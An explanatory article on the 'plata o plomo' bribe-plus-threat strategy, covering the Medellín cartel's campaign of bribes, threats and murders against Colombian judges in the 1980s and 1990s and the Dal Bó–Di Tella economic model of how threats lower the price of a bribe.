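# Plata o plomo: bribing officials under threat of violence

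## What the offer of silver or lead is

*Plata o plomo* is Spanish for "silver or lead", meaning money or bullets. Colombian drug cartels became known for making this offer to judges, police officers and politicians in the 1980s and 1990s. The cartels would pay officials who helped them and kill those who stood in their way. According to *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006), Colombian judges and other officials who worked against the drug trade often received the message "Plata o plomo?" during their first week in the job.

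They give no source for the first-week detail, and it should not be read as covering every new judge. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported on a 1987 survey by the Colombian think tank Instituto SER, in which 26.7% of 401 judges said that they had received bribe offers. That is a large minority, though judges who had accepted a bribe had good reason to keep quiet about the offer. The figure also does not show how many of the offers came with a threat.

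The phrase is most closely associated with Pablo Escobar, the head of the Medellín cartel. According to the journalist Mark Bowden's 2001 account, which Dal Bó and colleagues quote, Escobar mainly targeted the courts and most wanted to stop extradition, the handing over of suspects for trial abroad. Bowden wrote that the policy had every official in Bogotá "living in fear or under suspicion". Once everyone knows that officials are getting the offer, one who remains unharmed looks as if he took the bribe. Dal Bó and colleagues also cite a December 1999 newspaper report that traffickers in Mexico had been giving their allies and enemies the same choice for years.

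### How it differs from a bribe and from extortion

A *pressure group* is anyone who wants a favour from an official and has the means to pay him or hurt him. Economists use the term for any organised interest, such as a trade association, but here it will usually mean a cartel or a mafia. The favour may be a dropped charge, a lost file, a public contract or a vote. A *bribe* is the payment the official receives for doing the favour, and a *punishment* is the harm he suffers for refusing. A *threat* is a warning that punishment will follow refusal, and a group can make many threats without ever having to inflict the punishment. A *credible threat* is one that the official believes the group will carry out if he refuses.

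The punishment a group threatens need not be physical. Dal Bó and colleagues also count malicious lawsuits and smear campaigns in the press. For example, after a Colombian court convicted former president Álvaro Uribe of fraud and witness tampering in 2025, the presiding judge faced defamation and threats online, according to *People involved in the justice system*, guidance from the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA).

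A plain bribe is an offer that leaves the official no worse off if she refuses it. Suppose a trafficker's lawyer offers a judge money to throw out his client's case, and nothing more. If she says no, she goes home on the same salary as before. The offer may tempt her, and she may later regret accepting it, but it doesn't remove any option she already had. Politicians often complain that powerful interests constrain what they do. Dal Bó and colleagues argue that if such interests could only offer money, which a politician is free to turn down, there would be nothing to complain about and nobody would believe the complaint. The complaints therefore hint that something other than money is at work, although a politician may also complain to excuse a decision he wanted to make anyway.

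Suppose instead that a man stops the judge outside her house and tells her to throw the case out or die. If she obeys, she gets nothing for it except to be left alone. This is plain extortion: a threat with no reward for yielding. Both of the courses open to her are worse than the day before, when nobody had approached her. (Extortion in everyday speech often means squeezing money out of a shopkeeper. Here the thing extorted is an official decision.)

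Dal Bó and colleagues describe a large case of this kind from the Colombian war rather than the drug trade itself. In June 2002 the FARC, the country's main guerrilla army, demanded that 463 of 1,098 mayors resign or face kidnapping or assassination. It offered them nothing in return. Two months later, 222 of the 463 had resigned and two mayors had been killed. León Valencia, a political analyst and former guerrilla, called the method "tremendously cheap and efficient". The small number of killings supports "cheap", at least for those two months, but roughly half of the threatened mayors had stayed in their posts.

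The offer of silver or lead combines a bribe with a threat. A judge is paid if she throws the case out and shot if she does not. If she would have refused the bribe alone, she is worse off for having been approached, even after she takes the money. She is a victim of the group, but because she accepted its payment, the law may well treat her as its accomplice. This double position is peculiar to the combined offer, and it makes the official's conduct hard to judge from outside. An investigator who finds the payment can tell that she yielded, but not whether she would have done so for the money alone.

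### Why the two parts work together

A group with gunmen could threaten officials without spending money on bribes, and a rich group could bribe them and avoid the trouble that comes with killing judges. The reason one group would do both is easier to see by looking at when it has to pay the bribe and when it has to carry out the threat.

The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) argued in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, that a promise costs its maker something when it works, whereas "a threat is costly when it fails". A bribe is a promise, so the group has to pay each time it works. When a threat works, the group spends nothing more, because the official has complied and there is no punishment to carry out.

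Suppose a cartel approaches a hundred officials with both money and a threat, and ninety give in. The cartel owes ninety bribes and has ten punishments to carry out. If its reputation improves and ninety-nine give in the next time, it owes ninety-nine bribes and has one punishment to carry out. So as more officials give in, the cartel pays more in bribes and carries out fewer punishments. A group whose threats nearly always work can frighten a whole judiciary with a few murders. The FARC's campaign against the mayors came close to this, with 222 resignations and two deaths.

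Schelling noticed a further difference between bribes and threats when they are larger than necessary. If a group promises someone more than was needed to win him over and he accepts, it loses the difference. If it threatens him with more than was needed and he complies, it loses nothing, because it never has to carry out the threat. Schelling's example is a man who has only a grenade when tear gas would have been enough. He can threaten to blow up everyone in the room, himself included, and the excess doesn't matter as long as the others give in. A cartel therefore has little reason to fit the threat to the case and can threaten death over even a minor ruling, but it will want to haggle over every bribe.

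Schelling did not conclude that bigger threats are always better. A group may have to spend money to be able to make a threat and to show that it can; a cartel has to keep gunmen on its payroll whether or not it uses them. The threat may also fail, and then the group must either carry it out or be seen to have bluffed. Schelling gave several reasons why even a well-made threat might fail. The target may care less about the harm than most people would. He may not have understood the message, or not have believed it. Or he may be unable to comply, because he has already committed himself or because of an obstacle that the other side doesn't know about.

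Some judges will not give in to any threat, and some officials mistake a real warning for bluster. Others would give in but cannot, because a superior is watching the file or someone else now makes the decision. In each case the group has to punish the official without getting the favour it wanted. Killing a judge takes planning and people, and it may provoke a state that had been willing to ignore the group, so even a ruthless group has some reason for restraint. Schelling showed that threatening a chance of the terrible outcome can be better than threatening it for certain, provided the chance is large enough to frighten. He also pointed out that a threat can be carried out by accident, as when a guard dog bites a passer-by. Armed men who follow a judge to scare her may likewise kill her when she was about to sign.

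An official's decision depends on the difference between what happens if she accepts and what happens if she refuses. Money improves the first outcome and the threat worsens the second, so more of one can make up for less of the other. A group that offers money can make a milder threat, which costs less to carry out when an official refuses, and a group that makes a threat can offer less money. In their formal model of the offer, Dal Bó and colleagues found that a group able to use both will use some of each, because they assume that the first small amount of either costs almost nothing and that each further amount costs more than the last.

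Paying an official can also make the threat more effective. A threat works only if she believes that she will be safe if she obeys, since someone who expects to be shot whatever she does has no reason to comply. With plain extortion, she has only a killer's word for this. A group that also pays, and is known to pay, gives her some evidence that it treats people who cooperate differently from people who do not. The payment may also buy her silence, since an official who has only been frightened can go to the police once she feels safe, while one who has taken money would have to confess to it. It is hard to say how far cartels reason this way, but it would help explain why a group that could simply terrify people so often paid them too.

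### Forerunners: Bentham and Smith

Political writers compared money and fear as means of influence long before cartels existed. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham included a section headed "Bribery and terrorism compared" in his *Plan of Parliamentary Reform* (1817). According to Dal Bó and colleagues, he divided the "seductive" influences on political conduct into those that work through pleasure, which he called alluring, or bribery, and those that work through pain, which he called coercive, or terrorism. They cite him as a forerunner of their own theory, and he did make the same basic distinction. In that section, however, he was concerned with voters. It follows a section on the freedom of suffrage and comes shortly before one on the importance of secret voting.

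A secret ballot can protect voters from both bribes and threats, but it cannot easily protect a judge, because her ruling is public and the trafficker on trial is usually the first to hear it. A landlord could reward a tenant for voting the right way or evict him for voting the wrong way only if he knew how the tenant had voted. According to *Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and the Secret Ballot*, Bentham's case for the ballot fed a broad public debate, particularly in the 1830s, in which Mill took the other side. The debate was still going on in the House of Commons in 1853, when the MP Henry Berkeley asked leave to bring in a ballot bill. In the report of his speech on Dickens Journals Online, Berkeley allows that bribery, though indefensible, had "some redeeming features", but finds none in intimidation. He reckoned that there were 5,000 cases of intimidation for every case of bribery,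 and said that no law could protect the tenant, the tradesman or the debtor from it. The ratio is campaign rhetoric rather than a count, but it is what one would expect to hear if threats are as easy to make as Schelling's argument implies, because a landlord can threaten all his tenants and need evict only the few who defy him.

Adam Smith gave an example closer to the case of officials. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), he wrote that he did not expect Britain ever to restore free trade entirely, because the protected manufacturers had grown too strong for Parliament to cross. Liberty Fund's *Adam Smith on how “furious monopolists” will fight to the bitter end* reproduces the passage, in which he likens them to "an overgrown standing army". Smith wrote that a member of parliament who supports their monopoly gains popularity, influence and a reputation for understanding trade. One who opposes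 it, and has the authority to do real damage, can expect abuse, personal insults and sometimes "real danger", and neither honesty, rank nor public service will protect him. Like the cartel's offer, this combines a reward with a threat, but the reward is popularity instead of cash, and no one need have told the member the terms in advance, since he could infer them from what happened to his colleagues.

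Later economists continued to study rewards for officials but mostly neglected threats against them. Dal Bó and colleagues trace this through the theories of lobbying developed from the 1970s on. Many of these theories treat the policymaker as an auctioneer who collects bids from rival interests, always in the form of money or other benefits. They assume that the state has a monopoly on violence and that every deal is voluntary. Scholars of international relations, including Schelling, went on studying threats, but between countries. Dal Bó and colleagues brought threats back into the study of domestic politics.

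A judge who fears violence will presumably accept a smaller bribe than one who is safe, and it should be possible to work out how much smaller and how this affects the amount of corruption. Threats may also change who seeks office. Bribes alone might attract clever and greedy candidates, whereas bribes backed by threats might put off anyone with a decent alternative. If threats matter so much, a further question is how much influence bribes have without them, when the payer is a company, a lobby, or an AI system with money to spend and no means of hurting anyone.

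## Colombia, 1980s to 1990s: the Medellín cartel's offers to judges, police and politicians

Drug cartels were one of several armed groups that attacked Colombia's courts in the 1980s. In *Justice for Justice*, Bonilla Pardo (1992) collected 515 cases of violence against judges and lawyers between 1979 and 1991 for the International Commission of Jurists, a Geneva-based lawyers' organisation. He identified traffickers among the main perpetrators, along with soldiers, police officers, guerrillas and paramilitary groups (private armies, the best known of which traffickers had founded). He worked from newspapers, the files of human rights groups, and interviews with victims, relatives and court officials. Because he counted acts of violence, he covers officials who refused the traffickers in much more detail than those who took their money.

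### Making cases go away, 1976 to 1984

At first traffickers wanted particular cases dropped. In 1976 Mariela Espinosa Arango, a municipal judge in Itagüí, on the edge of Medellín, was handling a case in which police had arrested two people over 39 kilos of cocaine. She began to receive threats. In March 1977 killers shot two detectives who had helped seize the cocaine, and in 1981 they killed the man who had headed the local office of the DAS, the state security agency, at the time of the arrests. All three were important witnesses. Espinosa survived two bomb attacks, and in 1982 a fire destroyed her chambers and the files in them. The case had meanwhile passed to a judge in Pasto, in the far south-west, who eventually dropped the charges.

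Gunmen killed Espinosa outside her home in Medellín on 1 November 1989, thirteen years after the first threats and too late to affect the original case. Bonilla Pardo attributed the killing to personal revenge and a wish to remove any trace of the suspects' link to drugs, but it would also have reminded other judges that traffickers could retaliate years later.

He thought that attackers before 1983 were mostly punishing individual judges for individual rulings, not attacking the whole judiciary. He also described an informal arrangement from the 1970s in which Colombia's governments made it easy to bring drug dollars into the country but left judges and the police to deal with the crime itself. Poorly protected officials were therefore the main obstacle to a rich industry.

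Rodrigo Lara Bonilla, justice minister under President Belisario Betancur, ended that arrangement. He tightened controls on the transport and sale of drugs and on the chemicals used to make them, and he went after traffickers' property and aircraft. The traffickers tried bargaining and violence at the same time. They contacted the attorney general in 1983, and in October of that year the intelligence services foiled a plot to kill Lara. A second attempt killed him on 30 April 1984. Also in 1984, the traffickers sent the government a formal written proposal.

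If the aim of the murder was to be left alone, it backfired. Betancur's government sent traffickers before military courts and began using Colombia's 1979 extradition treaty with the United States. Traffickers who could bribe or threaten a judge in Medellín had little hope of doing so in Miami, so ending extradition became the cartel's main demand.

### The Supreme Court and the treaty, 1985 to 1987

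The treaty rested on a Colombian law, Law 27 of 1980, which opponents had asked the Supreme Court to strike down. The traffickers therefore had a small group of justices to pressure. In August 1985 the DAS disclosed that several justices of the court's constitutional chamber had received death threats telling them to support the lawsuit. Three weeks earlier, gunmen had killed Tulio Manuel Castro Gil, the judge investigating Lara's murder. The day after the killing, a caller told the prosecutor in Castro's court that he would be next.

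In November 1985 guerrillas of the M-19 movement seized the Palace of Justice, where the Supreme Court sat, and the army stormed it. About a hundred people died. The Los Angeles Times's *Murder, Threats, Bribery* (1989) reported that eleven of the court's 24 justices were killed and that many officials believed the Medellín cartel had paid for the attack. But Bonilla Pardo relied on a lawyer's review of the official inquiry, which found no evidence tying the guerrillas to traffickers in the siege. He also noted that incomplete ballistic tests traced the bullets that killed several justices to government-issued weapons. On that evidence, the siege should not be counted among the cartel's punishments. The court still had to take up the treaty case after losing nearly half its members.

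The threats continued after new justices took their seats. In January 1986 the court's president said publicly that several of them had received serious threats meant to influence their votes on the treaty. Later that year gunmen killed Justice Hernando Baquero Borda, who had helped write the treaty. In August three more justices received threats.

On 12 December 1986 the court declared the law unconstitutional on procedural grounds, because a minister standing in for the president had signed it. President Virgilio Barco signed it again, but the court annulled that version the following year. *Colombia Judges Ask for Better Protection* (1989), an Associated Press dispatch in the Los Angeles Times, therefore dates the treaty's end to 1987.

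Fear is the most likely explanation for the first ruling. The traffickers had stated in their threats what outcome they wanted, a justice associated with the treaty was dead, and the court then ruled as they had demanded. Bonilla Pardo called the decision understandable in the circumstances and saw it as a way of handing the responsibility back to the politicians. Nothing he reports suggests that anyone paid the justices. But the law's signature did have a defect, and a court under no pressure might also have struck the law down for it.

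Obeying the traffickers seems to have brought only limited safety. Bonilla Pardo observed that after the ruling they seemed to leave the Supreme Court alone and turn on politicians, the press and the government. But several justices received threats in October 1987 over a new drug law, and people who had already supported extradition remained at risk. In January 1987 a gunman in Budapest badly wounded Enrique Parejo González, the ambassador there, who had succeeded Lara as justice minister. A group named after the first Colombian extradited to the United States claimed the attack on behalf of "the Extraditables", the name the traffickers used to sign their communiqués. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that a congressman murdered in November 1989 had issued a report in favour of extradition eight years earlier.

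### How the offer reached officials

Traffickers usually began by hiring the best lawyers available, including former Supreme Court justices. If the lawyers failed, they offered bribes, and a judge who refused would then receive threats against himself and his family. The Los Angeles Times reported this sequence, attributing the last step to an unnamed foreign diplomat who monitored the courts. It differs slightly from the phrase "plata o plomo", in which the bribe and the threat come together. The difference would have mattered less as the cartel's reputation spread, because a judge who knew what had happened to others would understand even a polite offer of money as a threat.

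Many of the recorded messages were plain extortion and contained no offer. In 1988 a Bogotá judge found a note under her apartment door threatening her and her family if she did not acquit an accused trafficker. Her husband told her to resign, and she refused. The chief justice of Cali's superior court received condolence messages for his own death. In August 1989 judges in Cali received letters from the Extraditables promising to kill ten judges for every suspect sent to the United States. Some of these people may have received offers of money earlier and not said so.

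The punishments could reach one person after another on a single case, as they did after the murder of Guillermo Cano, editor of the newspaper *El Espectador*, in December 1986. A judge who charged Pablo Escobar with ordering the murder had to leave the country. Two judges who worked on the investigation received threats in 1988, and in March 1989 gunmen killed the lawyer representing the civil party. On 16 August 1989 Carlos Ernesto Valencia García, a judge of Bogotá's superior court, upheld the arrest warrant for Escobar. Gunmen killed him the same day, within minutes of his filing the decision according to Bonilla Pardo, and within hours according to Papers Past's *Judges live in fear*, a newspaper report from the time.

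Traffickers killed the attorney general, Carlos Mauro Hoyos, in January 1988 while trying to kidnap him. In August 1989 the prosecutor handling the case received a death threat by telephone and gave up the case, as the caller wanted. As far as the record shows, that prosecutor came to no harm. Gunmen killed the replacement, Gabriel Jaime Vélez Correa, that December. The threat applied to whoever held the job, so when the state replaced a frightened official, the new one faced the same danger and had more reason to be afraid.

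Police officers faced the same danger. Two days after Valencia's death, gunmen killed Colonel Waldemar Franklin Quintero, the police commander in Medellín, and, on the same day, Luis Carlos Galán, a leading presidential candidate. A judge investigating the colonel's murder was dead by December. Journalists have widely reported that Escobar paid gunmen a bounty for policemen killed in Medellín around 1990. Unlike an offer of silver or lead, such a bounty applies to honest and corrupt policemen alike, so an officer cannot escape it by looking the other way. Its likely effect is to make people leave the force.

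### How many received threats, and how many died

The most often quoted figure is that 1,600 of Colombia's 4,500 judges, just over a third, received threats. Dal Bó and colleagues take it from a book published in 2000, which attributes it to the International Commission of Jurists, and add that the judicial employees' union put the share closer to half. Bonilla Pardo, working for the same commission, could document only 124 death threats in thirteen years, and some of those were against private lawyers.

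Underreporting probably explains most of the gap. Bonilla Pardo warned that the true number was far higher than his, citing Bogotá's juvenile court judges, who had apparently received threats but never formally reported them. An estimate in the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1989) also supports this explanation. It put the number of judges handling narcotics cases at about 1,300 and said all of them had received death threats. If so, they would account for most of the 1,600. However, "all" sounds like a union's claim during a campaign for protection, and such totals may count both vague warnings and detailed plans to kill someone as threats. The safest conclusion is that threats were common among judges with drug cases, but the exact share is unknown.

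The published counts are consistent with roughly forty to fifty judges killed by the end of 1989. In August 1989 the Associated Press reported that 220 judges, magistrates and judicial employees had been killed since 1981. The Harvard Crimson's *Colombian Court Staff Strikes for Safety* (1989) gave almost the same total that November, with 43 judges and 179 other court employees killed over eight years. A Colombian news agency had counted at least 36 judges killed since the late 1970s, excluding the justices who died in the Palace of Justice siege.

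Colombia had 4,379 judges at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Colombian Judge Slain in Drug Traffic Capital*, so about one in a hundred had been murdered and perhaps one in three had been threatened. This roughly fits Schelling's argument that a threat that works need not be carried out.

The cartels did not commit all of these murders, although the Associated Press described the 220 deaths as part of a campaign to stop drug prosecutions. For 1989 and 1990, Bonilla Pardo found 20 murders and attempted murders of judges and prosecutors that were clearly connected with the victim's work. He attributed seven to traffickers and the rest to paramilitary groups, guerrillas and others. In the worst attack of those years, paramilitaries killed two judges and ten of their staff at La Rochela in January 1989. Bonilla Pardo mostly inferred who was responsible from what the victim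 was working on, because the courts had reached a guilty verdict in only 12 of his 515 cases.

### The strikes of 1989

Until 1989 the government's main response to the killings was life insurance. A 1987 decree, which Congress replaced with a law the next year, provided payments to the families of judicial officials who died by violence. This slightly reduced what a judge's family would lose if he refused a bribe and was killed, but it did not protect him from attack.

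Judges and court staff went on strike repeatedly that year. In early August about 18,000 of the country's 21,000 judges and judicial officials stopped work for a day after gunmen fired 200 bullets into the car of María Elena Díaz Pérez, a judge in Medellín. They struck again after Valencia's murder, and about 550 judges in Bogotá and the surrounding province announced that they would resign. A three-day strike in the autumn ended with their demands unmet, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Judges End Strike for Aid in Drug War*.

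Espinosa's murder set off the longest strike. All 42 of Medellín's appeal judges announced their resignations, although the Supreme Court usually refused to accept mass resignations. The Harvard Crimson listed the union's demands as bulletproof vests and cars, guns and weapons training, bodyguards, metal detectors, and devices to detect dynamite fumes.

Judges earned about $400 a month on average, according to Deseret News (1989), yet those who went on strike over the murder of colleagues did not include pay in their demands. Dal Bó and colleagues cite the strike as a sign of how much danger weighed on officials compared with money. The strike supports their point, although the settlement included a promise to study raises for judges with drug cases. The judges may also have cared more about pay than their demands suggest, since it was awkward to ask for more money while protesting the murders.

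The judges' strike ended after 13 days with a pledge of 345 vests and 50 armoured cars, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Assured Protection, Judges End Strike*. That was about one vest for every 13 judges, or one for every four judges with narcotics cases.

The government had already set up a security fund for the courts two days after Valencia's death, but some of the officials Bonilla Pardo consulted described it as a "ghost" office. Medellín's superior court did get a mobile police station and a metal detector at its entrance. Both were gone six months later, and the bodyguards were gone a few months after that. Protection went mainly to the highest courts and to the special courts for drug and terrorism cases, although trial judges were the largest group of victims.

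### Surrender and the ban on extradition, 1990 to 1991

After Galán's murder, President Barco declared war on the cartels and used an emergency decree to resume extradition without the treaty. The traffickers responded with bombings. By early November 1989, 186 reported bombings had killed 29 people in under three months. No one claimed responsibility, but the security forces assumed that the drug gangs were behind them.

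After César Gaviria became president in August 1990, his government promised traffickers who surrendered and confessed that they would get shorter sentences, be held in a secure prison and not be extradited. The Ochoa brothers, senior figures in the Medellín cartel, surrendered, and so did Escobar in June 1991. The bombings stopped. Bonilla Pardo credited these surrenders with a substantial fall in traffickers' violence against judges, although Enrique Low Murtra, a former justice minister who had promoted extradition under Barco, was murdered in April 1991.

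At the same time, an assembly of 74 members was writing a new constitution. The text it finished in July 1991 banned the extradition of Colombians by birth, as the traffickers had demanded since 1984. Since then, former traffickers and others have alleged that traffickers bribed delegates. The former traffickers may know what happened, but they may also want to boast, settle scores or please a prosecutor.

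Even if some delegates took money, the ban on extradition may not have depended on their votes. The government had already given up extradition for anyone who surrendered, so the ban made an existing policy permanent. Some delegates may have voted for it because they feared for their lives, wanted the bombings to end or objected on principle to sending citizens to foreign courts. The violence probably did more than any bribe to bring about the ban, because it had changed government policy before the delegates voted. It put pressure on the public and the whole government, while a private offer reached only one official.

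### Judges without names

The government also tried to protect judges from the cartels' bribes and threats by hiding their identities, since it could not keep their rulings secret. It had created special courts for public order cases in 1987, and a 1990 decree made their judges anonymous. Prosecutors and witnesses were also anonymous.

Keeping judges' identities secret made sense, because a cartel needs to know who is hearing a case before it can threaten or bribe the judge. But their names could still leak. In August 1991 gunmen in Bogotá fired machine guns at the armoured car of one of these judges, less than two months after she had convicted members of a paramilitary network for massacres of banana workers.

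It is hard to say whether the other anonymous judges were any safer. Traffickers attacked judges less often in 1991, but their leaders were surrendering in the same months, and attacks and threats from all sources rose from 15 clear cases to 22. Cumaraswamy (1998) examined the system for the United Nations in *Report on the mission of the Special Rapporteur to Colombia*. He accepted that judges had become targets, but he could not assess what these courts had achieved because he found no reliable source on the progress of their roughly 30,000 cases.

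He said more about the damage to defendants. The law defined the crimes so loosely that, according to one allegation he heard, the authorities charged a person with terrorism for blocking traffic. An anonymous witness's word alone was enough to arrest and hold a suspect, but not to convict. Defence lawyers had no right to cross-examine such witnesses until 1993, and seldom managed to do so afterwards.

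The worst abuse was the "cloning" of witnesses, in which the authorities presented one person as two or more witnesses. After twelve oil workers' union members were arrested on terrorism charges, an official watchdog found that some of the anonymous witnesses against them had been cloned. The prosecution service confirmed this for part of the testimony but kept the arrest orders in force.

Cumaraswamy also objected that hiding their identities made the judges less accountable to the public. Secrecy makes corruption harder to detect, since journalists and colleagues cannot notice when a judge they can't identify starts living beyond his salary. The government planned to close the courts by 30 June 1999.

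### Telling money from fear

Fear clearly caused some outcomes, such as the withdrawal of the prosecutor in the Hoyos case. In 1987 the Cali cartel, which had a reputation for preferring quiet bribery, threatened another prosecutor, in Cali, to stop him from appealing against a decision that would end a case against three well-known traffickers. He did not appeal, which was exactly what a bribed prosecutor would have done. The state first transferred him and later dismissed him for failing to appeal.

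Outcomes that clearly resulted from bribes are much harder to find, because a bribe, unlike a murder, leaves no body, and neither the payer nor the official has any reason to report it. The best evidence is still the 1987 survey of judges, which does not show how many accepted the offers they reported or how much they took. For a judge earning $400 a month, or $4,800 a year, even a $5,000 bribe would have more than doubled that year's income.

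Mark Bowden's description of Escobar's methods and the diplomat's account of threats after refused bribes are convincing about the general pattern, but neither can establish what motivated a particular judge.

It is unclear whether fear or bribery influenced some other decisions. One judge in Cali learned of a plan to kill him if he sent two men to trial for the murder of a prosecutor and members of her family. He sent them to trial anyway, and his superior court overturned the decision a few months later. The appeal judges may have been afraid or bribed, or they may have believed the evidence was too weak. The Pasto judge's reason for dropping the cocaine charges is also unclear.

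Colombian courts also freed many suspects without bribes or threats from a cartel. Bogotá alone had 150,000 criminal cases waiting for investigation in 1989, and one study found that 70% of criminal judges did not know what counted as proof of guilt under Colombian law. When Cumaraswamy visited in 1996, the country's chief prosecutor confirmed that 97% of crimes went unpunished. A trafficker's acquittal is therefore weak evidence of corruption, and a cartel may sometimes have bribed officials for an acquittal it would have got anyway because the investigation was poor.

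## 2003 to 2006: models of how a threat lowers the price of a bribe

The Colombian record rarely shows how much of an official's decision came from money and how much from fear. A formal model can show how the two should combine and how large a bribe to expect when it comes with a threat, though it cannot determine how much each influenced any one judge.

### Influence as an auction

Before models included threats against officials, the standard account was that interest groups bid for policy. Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston developed the general theory in 1986, and Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman applied it to trade protection in 1994. Each group offers the official a payment for each policy she might choose, and she picks the policy that leaves her best off, counting the payments and anything else she cares about. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003), in *Why Is There so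 Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, describe a variant in which legislators have most of the bargaining power and the threats come from officials. A committee chair can threaten an industry with regulation or hostile hearings until it contributes.

Rafael Di Tella, one of the economists behind the theory of silver and lead, told ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that he knew people who had worked in government and taken no money, yet had not delivered good regulation because they were thinking about what powerful interests could do to them and their families. He had also seen parties leave reformers to face the consequences of later attacks alone. These are one man's observations of a few acquaintances, but a model with bribes alone could not explain why officials who take no money fail to regulate well. In such a model, a country would need only honest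 regulators, since nobody could buy them.

### Threats without bribes

*Capture by Threat* (Dal Bó and Di Tella 2003) instead models politicians who are all honest and interest groups that can threaten but cannot pay. The best policy for the public depends on circumstances, which the model treats as random. When no group interferes, the politician always chooses that policy because he wants to win re-election. When groups can harass him, he chooses it only in some circumstances. In the rest, an honest and able leader adopts a bad policy or delays a reform that the country needs.

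A threatened minister compares what he would lose by giving in with the harm he would suffer by refusing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that he values another term at 100 and that a bad policy would cut his chance of getting one from 100% to 50%. He would lose 50 by giving in, so he gives in if a group can do him 70 worth of harm for going ahead with the reform. If he valued another term at 200, he would lose 100 by giving in, and he would hold out against the same threat.

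Dal Bó and Di Tella therefore advise the public not only to make harassment more expensive but also to give those in power rents, meaning benefits of office beyond ordinary pay. Rents, which economists usually treat as waste, give an official more to lose by disappointing voters. Dal Bó and Di Tella used this result to explain why political parties exist, comparing a party to the supervisor in theories of collusion inside firms, whom the owner must reward well enough that the staff cannot win him over. They added that voters might sensibly ignore bad press about a politician's private life and prefer "strong" leaders, since both make harassment less effective.

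The advice is easier to accept if every politician is honest. When some are corrupt, voters who ignore smears will also ignore some accurate reports, and rents will reward corrupt officials along with honest ones.

A model with threats alone also leaves out the bribe. In a 2002 working paper, Dal Bó and colleagues presented what they believed was the first model in which a group chooses the best combination of bribes and threats. They compared the plata o plomo offer with an armed robbery. The cartel also threatens harm, but it pays the official for a decision instead of demanding money.

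### The offer, step by step

The version published in 2006 begins with people deciding whether to seek office. The discussion below covers the next stage, in which an official already in office meets a pressure group.

The group wants a favour worth π to it, such as a dropped charge. It offers the official a bribe b if he grants the favour and threatens a punishment p if he does not. The official earns a fixed wage w. Granting the favour costs him c, which includes his guilt, the effort of keeping it secret and the risk that someone finds out. All these quantities are measured in money.

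If he accepts, he ends up with w + b − c. If he refuses, he ends up with w − p. He therefore accepts when

w + b − c ≥ w − p, which simplifies to b ≥ c − p.

In the basic version of the model by Dal Bó and colleagues, a pay rise does not make an official harder to corrupt, because he earns his wage whether or not he takes the bribe. In an extension, corrupt officials lose their wage if the courts catch them, so higher pay raises the price of a favour.

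The group offers only the smallest bribe that works, b = c − p, so each unit of harm it threatens lowers the bribe by one unit. It only has to choose how much of c to cover with the bribe and how much with the threat.

The group could threaten the full c and pay nothing. It holds back because some officials will refuse any offer, and it can't tell in advance which ones. It knows only that an official can and will accept with probability γ, the corruptible share, and that it will have to punish the rest.

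Both tools cost something to use. Delivering a bribe of size b costs the group βF(b), and delivering a punishment of size p costs it ρG(p). F and G stand for costs that begin at zero and climb more and more steeply. The parameter β is high where banks and auditors watch the movement of money. The parameter ρ is high where thugs are expensive, or where newspapers and courts refuse to help with a smear or a false charge. The group then chooses b and p to make its expected profit as large as possible:

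γ[π − βF(b)] − (1 − γ)ρG(p)

The official accepts with probability γ, and the group then gains the favour and pays the bribe. He refuses with probability 1 − γ, and the group then gains nothing and pays for the punishment. This formalises Schelling's observation that promises cost money when they succeed and threats cost money when they fail.

Replacing b with c − p leaves one thing to choose, the size of the threat. The best choice satisfies the first-order condition, which holds at the point where a slightly larger or smaller threat would no longer raise the profit:

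γβF′(c − p) = (1 − γ)ρG′(p)

F′ is the cost of one more unit of bribe, and G′ is the cost of one more unit of punishment. Threatening one more unit of harm lets the group cut the bribe by one unit. The left side is the average saving from this, since the group pays a bribe with probability γ. The right side is the average cost of the extra harm, which the group has to inflict with probability 1 − γ. The group should threaten more as long as the saving is larger than the cost.

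The condition also shows why the group combines bribes with threats. A group that made no threat would have to pay the full bribe of c. It would gain by adding a mild threat, because the first unit of punishment costs almost nothing and even a small cut in so large a bribe saves a good deal. Likewise, a group that threatened a punishment of the full c and paid nothing would gain by adding a small bribe, which costs almost nothing and lets it reduce punishments that have become expensive.

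The value of the favour, π, does not appear in the condition. It determines whether the group approaches the official, but not how much it offers him. A cartel with a fortune at stake would offer a judge the same bribe as one trying to save a single shipment, unless the more valuable favour is riskier or more shameful to grant.

The smallest favour worth pursuing is the entry threshold, π̄. Setting the expected profit to zero gives

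π̄ = βF(b) + [(1 − γ)/γ]ρG(p)

The first term is the cost of one bribe. The fraction (1 − γ)/γ is the number of refusals per acceptance, so the second term is the cost of all the punishments the group inflicts to obtain one favour. When the threshold falls, groups with less at stake find it worth approaching officials. Dal Bó and colleagues used the threshold as an inverse measure of state capture, their term for how far private groups control public decisions.

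### A worked example

Suppose yielding costs the official c = 100 and half of all officials are corruptible, so γ = 1/2. A bribe b costs βb²/100, with β = 1, and a punishment p costs ρp²/100.

With no threat available, the group has to offer a bribe of 100. Delivering it costs 100²/100 = 100, so the threshold is 100.

Now suppose the group can also threaten, with ρ = 1. Bribes and punishments cost the same to deliver, and acceptance and refusal are equally likely, so the group offers a bribe of 50 and threatens a punishment of 50. Each costs 50²/100 = 25 to deliver. With one refusal for every acceptance, one favour costs the group 25 + 25 = 50, half of what it cost with bribes alone.

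A group that could only bribe would not pursue a favour worth 60 if the bribe cost 100. A group that could only threaten would have to threaten a punishment of 100, and because one official refuses for each one who yields, it would also spend 100 on punishment for every favour it won. A group that can do both makes a profit. If it approaches a hundred officials, the fifty who accept bring in 3,000 and cost 1,250 in bribes, and punishing the fifty who refuse costs another 1,250, which leaves 500.

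An official who accepts receives 50 for something that costs him 100, and one who refuses suffers a punishment of 50. Either way, he is 50 worse off than if the group had never approached him, whereas with bribes alone he would have broken even. The 2006 paper's prediction about who seeks public office is based on this loss.

The table gives results for other values, changing one parameter at a time from the case γ = 1/2, β = 1 and ρ = 1.

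| Case | Bribe | Punishment | Entry threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat possible | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Threats and bribes, ρ = 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Punishing costs four times as much, ρ = 4 | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Four in five officials corruptible, γ = 0.8 | 20 | 80 | 20 |
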